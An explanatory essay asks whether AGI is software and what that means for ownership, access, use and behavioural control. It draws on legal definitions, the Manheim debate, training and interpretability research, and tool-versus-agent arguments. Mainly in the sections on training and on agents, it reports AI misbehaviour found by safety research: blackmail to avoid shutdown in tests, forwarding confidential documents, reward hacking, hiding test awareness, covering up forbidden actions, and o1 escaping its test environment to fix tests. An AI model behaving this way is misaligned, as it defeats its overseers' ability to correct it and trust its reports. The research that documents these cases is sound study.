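# Is AGI software? How the classification affects who owns, uses and controls it

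## What software is and what an AI model consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The companies that hope to build it sell their current systems much as other firms sell software. Customers open an account, accept the terms and pay by the month or by usage. Many people who argue about AGI assume that it will be a software product too. Others think that a trained, general and autonomous system is closer to a workforce, a weapon or a mind than to a software product, and that the rules for software products are a poor guide to who should control it.

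Suppose a company sells access to a system that can do most office work. An insurer buys access and wants to use the system for any lawful purpose, including ones the company dislikes. The government wants it for its own agencies and also wants the power to keep it from certain other buyers. Members of the public, who bought nothing, want a say because the system will handle their insurance claims and may take their jobs. If the system is ordinary software, the company's position looks strong, because it made and owns the system and everyone else gets only what it agrees to license. How much of this follows from calling the system software depends on what that word covers and which part of the system it is applied to.

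### Narrow and wide definitions of software

In everyday use, software means the instructions that tell a computer what to do, together with the data they need. Official definitions differ on whether software includes the data. American copyright law uses the narrow sense. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* defines a program as a set of statements or instructions for use in a computer, directly or indirectly, to bring about a certain result. Copyright covers the program's expression but not its algorithms or methods.

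NIST's *software*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines software more broadly as computer programs "and associated data" that may change while the programs run. Electropedia's *software*, an entry in an international vocabulary for electrical engineers, is broader still, covering procedures, rules and documentation, including help messages and installation instructions.

The choice between these hardly matters for a word processor, but it matters a good deal for an AI model, because most of the model's value lies in a collection of numbers.

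### From source code to weights

A programmer writes software as source code, which is text in a programming language. The source code of a payroll program, for example, might include a rule that hours above 40 earn one and a half times the normal rate. Another program, the compiler, translates the source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor can execute. If the payroll program calculates overtime incorrectly, someone can find the faulty line, change it and compile the program again.

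A language model starts with code as well. Engineers specify an architecture, the design of a neural network: which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. The design leaves open the values of billions of these numbers, the weights, and training fills them in. A training program runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the network's guess about the next word with the word that actually follows, and computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then adjusts each weight, in the simplest version by the rule

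$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the weight, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. After an enormous number of repetitions the network predicts text well. Later rounds of training adjust the same numbers again, so that the model follows instructions and refuses some requests. People choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error. Nobody chooses an individual weight. The training process sets the values autonomously, with some guidance from the selected data, as the legal paper *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains.

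Inference means running the finished model. The weights are a very large file that cannot run on its own, so an ordinary program loads them and converts the user's text into numbers. The program then performs the multiplications specified by the architecture to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The code for training and inference is therefore software under any definition. The weights are software if the definition includes associated data, but it is doubtful whether they are if it includes only instructions. People who deny that AI models are software are mostly thinking of the weights.

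### Model, AI system and hosted service

Lawyers and engineers also use "model" and "system" loosely, which causes trouble when a regulation gives different duties to the makers of each. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that most official definitions derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's own usage was inconsistent, with a single 2024 memorandum defining an AI model in five ways, including as a component of a system, a representation of something in the world, and any function from inputs to outputs.

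The definitions that Sun and colleagues propose are easier to apply. A model is the trained weights plus the architecture needed to use them. An AI system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. To sort the parts, they check whether each is necessary for inference, whether training changed it, and whether it usually stays fixed once the system is in use. The weights meet all three criteria. A user's prompt is not part of the model because it is only temporary input, and neither are the intermediate results of the calculation, which are discarded afterwards. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model attaches to each request, can alter the output greatly, but it belongs to the system and not to the model because training did not produce it. The same is true of a database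 that the system searches for documents to add to the prompt.

In the technical sense, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Engineers usually build one by running a model inside a loop of ordinary code, which passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser and returns the results to the model.

The code around a model can greatly affect how well it performs, so claims about what "the AI" can do are often about a particular system built around a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the ARC Prize organisation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% with the standard test code and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning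 from one request to the next.

In a hosted service, the company keeps the weights on computers it controls and runs the system there. Customers send requests over the internet and get results back, so the insurer in the example never holds a copy of the system. With an open-weight model, the insurer could download the weights and run them on its own machines.

### What counts as AGI, and how close systems are

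The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in an article on military automation and the risks of technology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition of it as systems that rival the human brain and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. A group of researchers coined the term again a few years later without knowing of his article.

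OpenAI's 2018 charter has the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes Google DeepMind's 2023 alternative, which has levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" and rates breadth of ability separately from performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% using the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. The researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns skills that are new to it.

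These definitions measure different things, so the same system can meet some and fail others. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The disagreement among definitions is harder to dismiss, because better test scores do not settle which test should count.

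Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology long included a clause that would have ended its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the companies tried to make the clause workable. By one report, they agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they replaced the clause with fixed dates, having found it too hard to determine when AGI had been reached.

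After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang had used a modest standard earlier in the year, under which an agent would qualify by creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that researchers are just as divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, while Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, thinks today's systems still need far too much data and computing power to qualify.

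The AI systems of late 2026 are capable of a wide range of tasks. According to the AGI Society's review, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Its score on AutomationBench was lower, at 41.4%. OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says that a stronger, unreleased model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it.

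Long unsupervised work is less dependable. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the model can work alone for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, or about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The article also describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The office system in the example is thus not far from what companies already sell, but a sensible buyer would still check its work.

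### What people expect of a software product

Calling AGI software usually leads people to expect that its maker will own it and license it to users, that an extra copy will cost almost nothing, and that the seller will set terms the buyer can only accept or refuse. They also expect the maker to fix faults with patches, offer narrow warranties, limit its liability through the licence, and release new versions without a permit.

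Of these expectations, only cheap copying comes from the technology itself. Model weights are a file of numbers that can be copied as easily as a payroll program, although running a large model takes expensive hardware. The other expectations depend at least partly on law, contracts and commercial habit, any of which can change even if the technology doesn't.

The US government, for example, normally buys commercial software under the licence that the seller offers to the public, according to SamSearch's *12.212 Computer software*, a summary of the purchasing rule. This does not apply if the licence conflicts with federal law or does not meet the government's needs. The contract must also state the government's rights to use, modify, copy and disclose the software, as SamSearch's *27.405-3 Commercial computer software* explains, and the parties can negotiate for more or fewer rights than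 usual.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) prevents software makers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to anyone injured by a defective product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026.

### Ownership and three kinds of control

Ownership is a legal right to a thing, which normally includes the right to license it and to keep others from using it. A company can have valuable rights to an AI model without owning it. Since April 2026, for example, Microsoft has held a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft can build a business on those models, but OpenAI may also license them to Microsoft's competitors.

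Control of access is the power to decide who can have or run a model, and a body can hold it without owning any part of the model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country because of how OpenAI had collected and used personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that this remedy applied to the service, while the disputed data may already have influenced the model's weights.

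Control of use is the power to decide what a model may be used for. Developers usually assert it through a usage policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden purposes. The company in the example might forbid the insurer from rejecting a claim that no person has reviewed. The insurer would still have full access to the system, which might be able to reject claims on its own.

Control of behaviour is the power to shape what a model does or refuses to do, mainly through training. Fine-tuned models produce far less offensive text than a random sample of their training data would contain. Developers achieved this by changing the weights, without needing any promise from users. Whoever builds a system around a model also has some of this power. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material after finding that parts of their application,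 not the underlying model, had drawn it out.

The company in the example could therefore remain the undisputed owner and still lose much of what it cares about. A statute could decide who gets access, and a determined buyer could negotiate the removal of restrictions on use. The training would still affect every answer the system gave, regardless of who was using it.

### Software under one law and not under another

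Lawmakers define a legal category for the purposes of a particular law, so the same AI system can fit the category in one law but not in another. For example, the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems, along with operating systems and applications, as examples of software, and treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet. The aim is to let injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was at fault. Source code alone does not count as a product, because the directive classes it as information.

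The EU's AI Act, by contrast, aims to identify systems that need their own rules. The European Commission's *Recital 12*, part of the Act's preamble, therefore distinguishes AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems" by their capacity to infer, and excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. *The ReAIlity of What an AI System Is* (2025), from the law blog Privacy World, notes that the Commission's guidelines place spreadsheets, database systems and hand-written scripts outside the Act. An AI system can, without contradiction, be software for the purpose of deciding who pays for an injury and something more than traditional software for deciding which systems need extra supervision.

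Other laws split the system into pieces. Copyright can protect the training and inference code as a computer program, but whether it can protect the weights is an open question, according to *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024). US federal purchasing rules classify computer databases separately from computer software. A federal contracting officer might therefore list the inference code as software and the weights as data, while a judge in Brussels deciding an injury claim would treat the whole system as one product.

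## Whether a trained model is software: how it is made, tested and changed

A legislator can define AI models as software, but that doesn't make the methods of software development work on them. In January 2024 the researcher David Manheim argued that AI is not software, because people make, test and change it differently from software. He thought the label confused political and ethical discussion as well as technical work.

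### Manheim's argument

Manheim first describes how people make ordinary software. Someone decides what the computer should do, works out how to make it do that, and writes instructions that another person can read. If the result is wrong, the fault is in the instructions. Programmers look for these faults with unit tests, small automatic checks that run one part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the known answer.

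Many things on a computer are not software in this sense. People edit and store wedding photographs with software, but if the pictures are bad they blame the photographer, and changing the source code would not fix them. A video meeting also depends on software throughout, but when it goes badly the cause is usually the people in it.

Manheim groups generative AI with the photographs and the meeting because nobody writes the weights. The makers of a language model also have no list of requested features. They find out much of what it can do after training, often by giving it exams meant for people, whereas the makers of a payroll program know what it should do before they write it. Wrong answers on these exams are expected and lower the model's score, but a single failed unit test means the program is wrong and someone should fix it.

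Developers also repair a model differently from a conventional program. Its training data and training program are the nearest thing it has to source code, but developers seldom go back to these when they want different behaviour. Instead, they train the finished model further or change the prompt.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, now trains them with the help of a long document that describes the values and behaviour it intends. This document, *Claude's Constitution*, is a specification of a sort, but no programmer turns it into code clause by clause, and the company warns in it that Claude's behaviour might not always match. The company has to sample its models' responses to find out what values they express in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations.

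### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, took the point about origins further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights and can print out every weight, but they cannot tell from either how the finished numbers produce a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can train a system towards good behaviour but cannot choose what it will end up pursuing.

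Many people who are more hopeful about AI accept the premise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and calls this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The essay *The Beauty of Something Grown*, however, offers the steam engine as a precedent. People ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them, so the ignorance may be temporary. If it is, "grown, not crafted" will still accurately describe how models are made, but it will be a poorer guide to how well their makers can control them.

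### The replies

Manheim's readers objected at length, and I think they were right about the definition. Running a model means executing code, from loading the weights to picking the next word. A programmer could even write the weights into the source code as constants and compile everything into a single program, which would give the same answers and would plainly be software. Programs have always included data. A video game is full of images and sounds, and nobody calls it only partly software. The comparison with photographs also leaves out a difference in use, since people look at a photograph but run a model's weights on new input, much as they would run a program.

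The other differences turn up in ordinary software too. Many programs use random numbers, and an engineer can make a model's answers repeatable enough for unit tests by fixing the random seed and the settings for word choice. Programs write other programs. Bugs often come from combinations of code, data and hardware that nobody foresaw, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and cause an error that nobody programmed. Many programs have no unit tests, and some unit tests are themselves wrong. Lenders have relied on statistical models since the 1950s. On this view, Manheim was comparing AI with an ideal of software that programmers rarely see in practice. Some readers also found the word "software" useful because everyone knows that software can break or be misused, which keeps discussion on problems that someone could fix.

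The most practical reply came from systems engineering. An engineer who designs a car's steering assumes every part will sometimes fail, and adds a second motor, sensor and power supply. Two independent systems that each fail with probability $p$ will both fail with probability $p^2$, so if each fails once in a thousand drives, they fail together once in a million. Engineers can treat a model as another unreliable part by running several models on separate sensors and acting on the most cautious result, or by writing ordinary code that stops the robot when the input looks unlike anything in the training data.

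Manheim answered that surrounding code constrains a model without making it better understood. Factory managers also use statistical methods to reduce errors by their staff, but this doesn't make the staff software. The arithmetic also assumes that the failures are independent, but two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake on the same question, in which case the second copy adds little. A car also has an obvious safe state, which is to stop, but the equivalent is less clear for a general assistant halfway through a week's office work.

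### A person is chemistry too

Manheim's favorite reply came from a reader called gjm, who suggested that an AI system is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry. Engineers can sometimes fix an unstable training run by changing the code, just as doctors can sometimes treat a patient with a chemical. But code usually does little to explain why a model gave a particular piece of advice, just as chemistry does little to explain why someone took a new job. Manheim conceded in a follow-up essay that in this sense he had been wrong.

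Manheim developed the follow-up with another researcher, Abram Demski, who had compared AI with the arrival of software. Programming became a profession separate from circuit design, with its own mathematics. A hardware enthusiast could once have called the word "software" misleading, because a program is only a physical state of a machine and does nothing that the hardware doesn't do. This was true, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the new profession. Demski and Manheim think deep learning is a change of similar size. Some people who write excellent prompts for language models cannot write code, and no one understands large sections of a model the way someone understands each large section of a software project. They borrowed the name "deepware" for the new layer.

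The reader gjm was less sure that the change was so great. He or she pointed out that a monstrous Excel spreadsheet is also software, though people don't debug it as they would a conventional program, and suggested that AI might be like that, "but more so". Manheim replied that even the worst spreadsheets in finance need only patience, not new concepts. Their disagreement depends on whether the usual ways of finding and repairing faults still work on a model.

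### One overtime error, two repairs

Suppose an employee earns $20 an hour, and $30 an hour for any hours above 40 in a week. She is paid every two weeks, and works 46 hours in the first week and 34 in the second. The company owes her $1,660, which is 74 hours at $20 and six at $30. Its payroll program adds the two weeks together and counts only hours above 80 as overtime, so it pays her $1,600.

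After she complains, a programmer runs the program on her hours and gets the same wrong amount. He follows the calculation to the line that adds the weeks together too early, and changes it so that the program compares each week's hours with 40. He writes a new unit test for this case and runs the old tests again. Then he runs last year's hours through both versions and lists every payslip that differs. Each should belong to someone who worked more than 40 hours in one week of a pay period and fewer than 40 in the other. If anyone else's pay has changed, the repair has had a side effect, which he can trace the same way. As the critics would point out, a hurried programmer might skip half of these steps, but the fault was in a particular place and the rest of the code is unchanged.

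Suppose the staff also ask an AI model about their pay, and it makes the same mistake. An engineer asks it the question in 200 wordings and gets $1,600 in 30 of the answers, mostly when the wording mentions two-week pay periods. She has found a pattern, but there is no line of code she can look up to explain it. The mistake may come from training text that contained many simpler sums, or bad advice from an internet forum.

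The easiest way for her to fix the mistake is without changing the model. She can add an instruction to the system prompt, or have the system pass the hours to the corrected payroll program and report the result. A sensible company would probably do this for arithmetic. But it repairs only that AI system, and anyone who runs the same weights elsewhere will still get the old mistake.

To repair the model itself, she could train it further on a few thousand overtime questions with correct answers. This adjusts weights that the model also uses for tax questions and French grammar. She then asks 200 new questions that were not in the training set. Suppose the model gets them all right. If its true error rate on such questions were $p$, the chance of this would be

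$$(1-p)^{200}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1.5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1.5%, but only for questions like those she asked. For side effects she has no list of payslips to compare, because nobody has a list of everything the model can do. She reruns broad tests of its other abilities and its refusals, and looks for changes. The model might now promise overtime to managers who aren't entitled to it, or it might have become worse at something that nobody thought to test.

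### How far training reaches beyond the trained cases

The engineer's extra training may have taught the model the weekly rule, or only how to answer questions that resemble her examples. Developers have studied the same uncertainty in more serious faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses one that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests where the model acted as an autonomous agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with.

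They first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests and showed the assistant behaving well. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced it to about 1%.

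A much smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which an assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, did just as well, although it looked nothing like the tests. The quality of these examples mattered a great deal. Without a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the document training also survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for outputs that score well.

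Training a model on close copies of a test can also make the test a poor guide to the model's behavior in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero through such training, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on broader material.

These results come from a developer testing its own models, mostly the small and middle-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, where a model learns to collect the reward without doing the task as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports their caution, reporting that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that reward hacking can produce.

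Training a model on good rules can even make it worse in some respects, as if correcting one line of a program had caused a fault elsewhere. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow several kinds of constitution. The share of its answers that a judge flagged as subtly misaligned rose from 1.0% to between 15.0% and 40.5%, depending on the kind of constitution. Some of these answers were only politically sensitive, and the researchers found no egregious cases on that test. On another test, two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, which the original model had declined to do.

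The prospects are better for faults that people know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose, test and repeatedly improve training methods for ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods greatly reduced the faults while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The overtime error is also measurable, since anyone can check the sum.

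At the end of 2026, alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, according to Anthropic's interpretability team (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now spends much of its time investigating misbehaviour after it happens, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

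### Reading and editing the weights

Models would be much more like payroll programs if engineers could find the numbers responsible for a fault and change only those. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do, and *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how their hopes have risen and fallen several times. They first looked for single neurons, the small calculating units of a network, that each stood for one concept. When this failed, they tried to map combinations of neurons, with some success in 2023. But the maps turned out vaguer than they looked, and different teams drew different maps of the same model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why, by December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more limited practical problems.

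In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons had been readable all along. A famous neuron in an image model, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, had convinced many researchers that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata had helped to make that case, but he now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. A neuron can push a model's calculation in two opposite directions, and he estimates that about 90% of these directions in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he can now explain about 70% of a sample of neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, up from 1.7% in 2023.

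The essay *I Can See Everything* cautions that the much-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also worries that researchers could understand much about each neuron and still miss what several do together.

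Even a readable model may be hard to edit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see what each one contributed. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved were related to that fact. An engineer who wanted to correct the overtime rule might therefore be able to read the relevant neurons and still have to alter many of them, including some that also affect other outputs. For example, one neuron in a Llama model pushes it towards the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to make the model less useful to hackers might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

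Other tools are more useful for finding faults than for repairing them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to translate the numbers inside a running model into ordinary sentences. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these translations showed that the model sometimes identified a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. This matters for the checks in the overtime example, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. The training does not directly reward faithful translations, so the auditors confirmed their findings by other methods.

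Developers can also plan for changes before training. In 2026, Anthropic published work on confining knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses to separate modules that can be switched on or off. Of these methods, this is the most like an ordinary software setting, but it doesn't help with unexpected faults.

### What a model's holder can and cannot control

Whoever has the weights can run the model, copy it, train it further, delete it or keep it from other people. But they do not have a programmer's ability to change one thing and leave everything else alone. If the insurer in the earlier example downloaded an open-weight model and trained it to question more claims, the model would probably do so, but it might also become careless with medical records, and the insurer would have to test for that. A government that seized the weights from their developer would have the same problem.

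The developer of a model has the training data, the records of past experiments and the staff who ran them, which are real advantages when it has to correct a fault. These advantages give some support to the argument that the developer should keep control because nobody else understands the model, but the staff could work for someone else, and even they are often surprised by what training does. Others argue that if the makers don't understand their models, the state should take them over, but doing so would not help the state understand them any better. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build the most powerful systems, which follows from this lack of understanding only if mistakes in training these systems would be catastrophic.

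Each of these conclusions depends on a further premise about who would be more careful, who would answer to the public, or how much damage a mistake could do, and that premise does not follow from the fact that nobody wrote the weights.

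## Whether a general, autonomous system is a tool or an agent

The insurer in the earlier example will want to know whether the system waits for a clerk's question or handles claims by itself, even if it doesn't care how its supplier produced the weights. This determines how many clerks the insurer needs and how closely they have to watch the system. The system looks like a tool if it waits for questions but more like staff if it handles claims by itself, and the rules for software licences barely cover staff.

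### Built, owned and controlled by people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known statement of the tool view in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) reports that he thinks it is a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill humanity, because AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. He also thinks the free market should decide AI's future, a theme of Andreessen and Casado's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast episode about the essay.

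People can build and own something without controlling it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes because its trading program sent orders that nobody had intended. The program was ordinary software with no mind of its own. Andreessen's argument is a fair reply to stories about murderous robots, but it doesn't rule out failures like this one.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a more detailed case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), where he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. He traces the fear of AGI to three fallacies. The first, unlimited generality, is the idea that one machine could be good at everything. The second, anthropomorphism, is attributing human-like goals, desires and survival instincts to machines. The third, omnipotence, is the assumption that superior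 calculation would give a machine control over physical resources and social institutions.

He is most persuasive about omnipotence. The AI-managed shop in San Francisco could not keep up with its rent, and a smarter manager would still need a landlord, suppliers and a bank. But people have reason to argue about who controls a system long before it could take over the world. AGI also doesn't require unlimited generality, since a system could run a claims department without being good at everything.

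Anthropomorphism is a harder matter. Mueller is right that intelligence alone does not give a machine a survival instinct. But Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests, and a real engineer would have received the same threat whether or not the models had anything like a human desire to live.

An earlier version of the paper came with a warning that the myth of an omnipotent AGI draws attention away from the risks of particular applications and encourages centralised control of the digital economy (Internet Governance Project, *Did AGI write this paper?*, 2024). In July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly asked whether AI will "be centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or be a tool that empowers everyone (Battelle, *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, 2026). But calling something a tool doesn't determine whether its use is restricted, since cranes are tools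 and many countries require their operators to hold a certificate.

### General capability as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become far more capable than people without being an artificial mind with goals of its own. He proposed that general capability could come as "comprehensive AI services", each of which takes an input, performs a bounded task and returns a result. He gave the example of an excellent translation service, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry but would use it only to translate the text it was given. It would not need money or power, and its task would end when the translation was finished.

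The services become general because they include the development of new services. If a hospital wanted a better way to schedule surgery, development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, suggest designs, build and test one, and later monitor and upgrade it. The whole collection could eventually do any task people wanted, though no single service could. Drexler sees agents as one class of product among many, and thinks progress doesn't require a self-transforming agent. This version of AGI looks the most like an ordinary software business. Development is separate from use, so engineers can test each product at length before its release.

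Drexler expects people to hand over tactical decisions, where reaction time counts, and to keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. He thinks the services could still help criminals and make dangerous agents easier to build.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model of AI as services fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Companies do sell AI as services, many of them narrow. But the same model can translate a contract, write a program and assess an insurance claim, so the limits on a service are often in the code and prompts around the model. An insurer could buy a system that only reads claim forms without knowing what else the underlying model can do. Some buyers will also want a system with an open-ended goal,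 such as earning as much money as it can with little supervision, and a set of bounded services is a poor substitute for that.

### Tools that become agents

The argument over tools and agents is older than language models. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his complaints, that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

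Karnofsky described the difference as a single step in a program. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A; D)$$

where $D$ is the available data and $P(A; D)$ is the score that the program predicts for action $A$. The tool then displays the best action, $A^{*}$, with its likely results and the alternatives. The agent carries it out. Where programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can choose the tool, and Karnofsky thought they could do this with most or all modern software. He concluded that people should picture AGI as a tool by default.

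Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he called such a system a planning oracle. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but few people could judge a plan to reorganise a hospital, and the tool's summary might leave out a serious drawback or present it in the most attractive light. Another difficulty, as *Tools want to become agents* points out, is that a planning tool is itself an unusually effective resource for its user. If the insurer asks for the cheapest way to run its claims department, a good planner may well recommend putting itself in charge.

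The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that competition would push people the same way. Suppose a human reviewer accounts for a fraction $h$ of the time a job takes. Even an infinitely fast machine can then speed up the whole job by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

so a trading firm whose staff cause half the delay can never trade more than twice as fast until it removes them. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also describes what happened in chess matches between teams of people and computers. At first the people chose most of the moves and used the computers to catch blunders. Later they picked among the computers' suggestions. From about 2007 a growing share of games turned on the people's own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

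Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because they can choose which data to study, how long to calculate and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, since it can decline to act, but it doesn't follow that a buyer should prefer the agent. A bank may have good reasons not to give a guard a master key, even though the key would only add to what the guard can do. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the spread of agents, but expects continued pressure to adopt them.

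As of late 2026, Gwern's economic prediction looks right. *AI #191*, an October issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes Anthropic's Claude Duet as a rival to other "proactive agents" called Muse and Dot. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say such products exist because customers want them. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because modern agents get much of their ability from predicting text, which involves no action in the world, and only part from reinforcement learning.

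Karnofsky's claim that carrying out an action is a separable step has held up better than his picture of how AI would work by default. Whoever controls the code around a model can make the system display each proposed action and wait for approval, so the same weights can serve as a tool at one time and an agent at another. But the approval step works only if the model can't bypass that code. Yudkowsky and Soares write that OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

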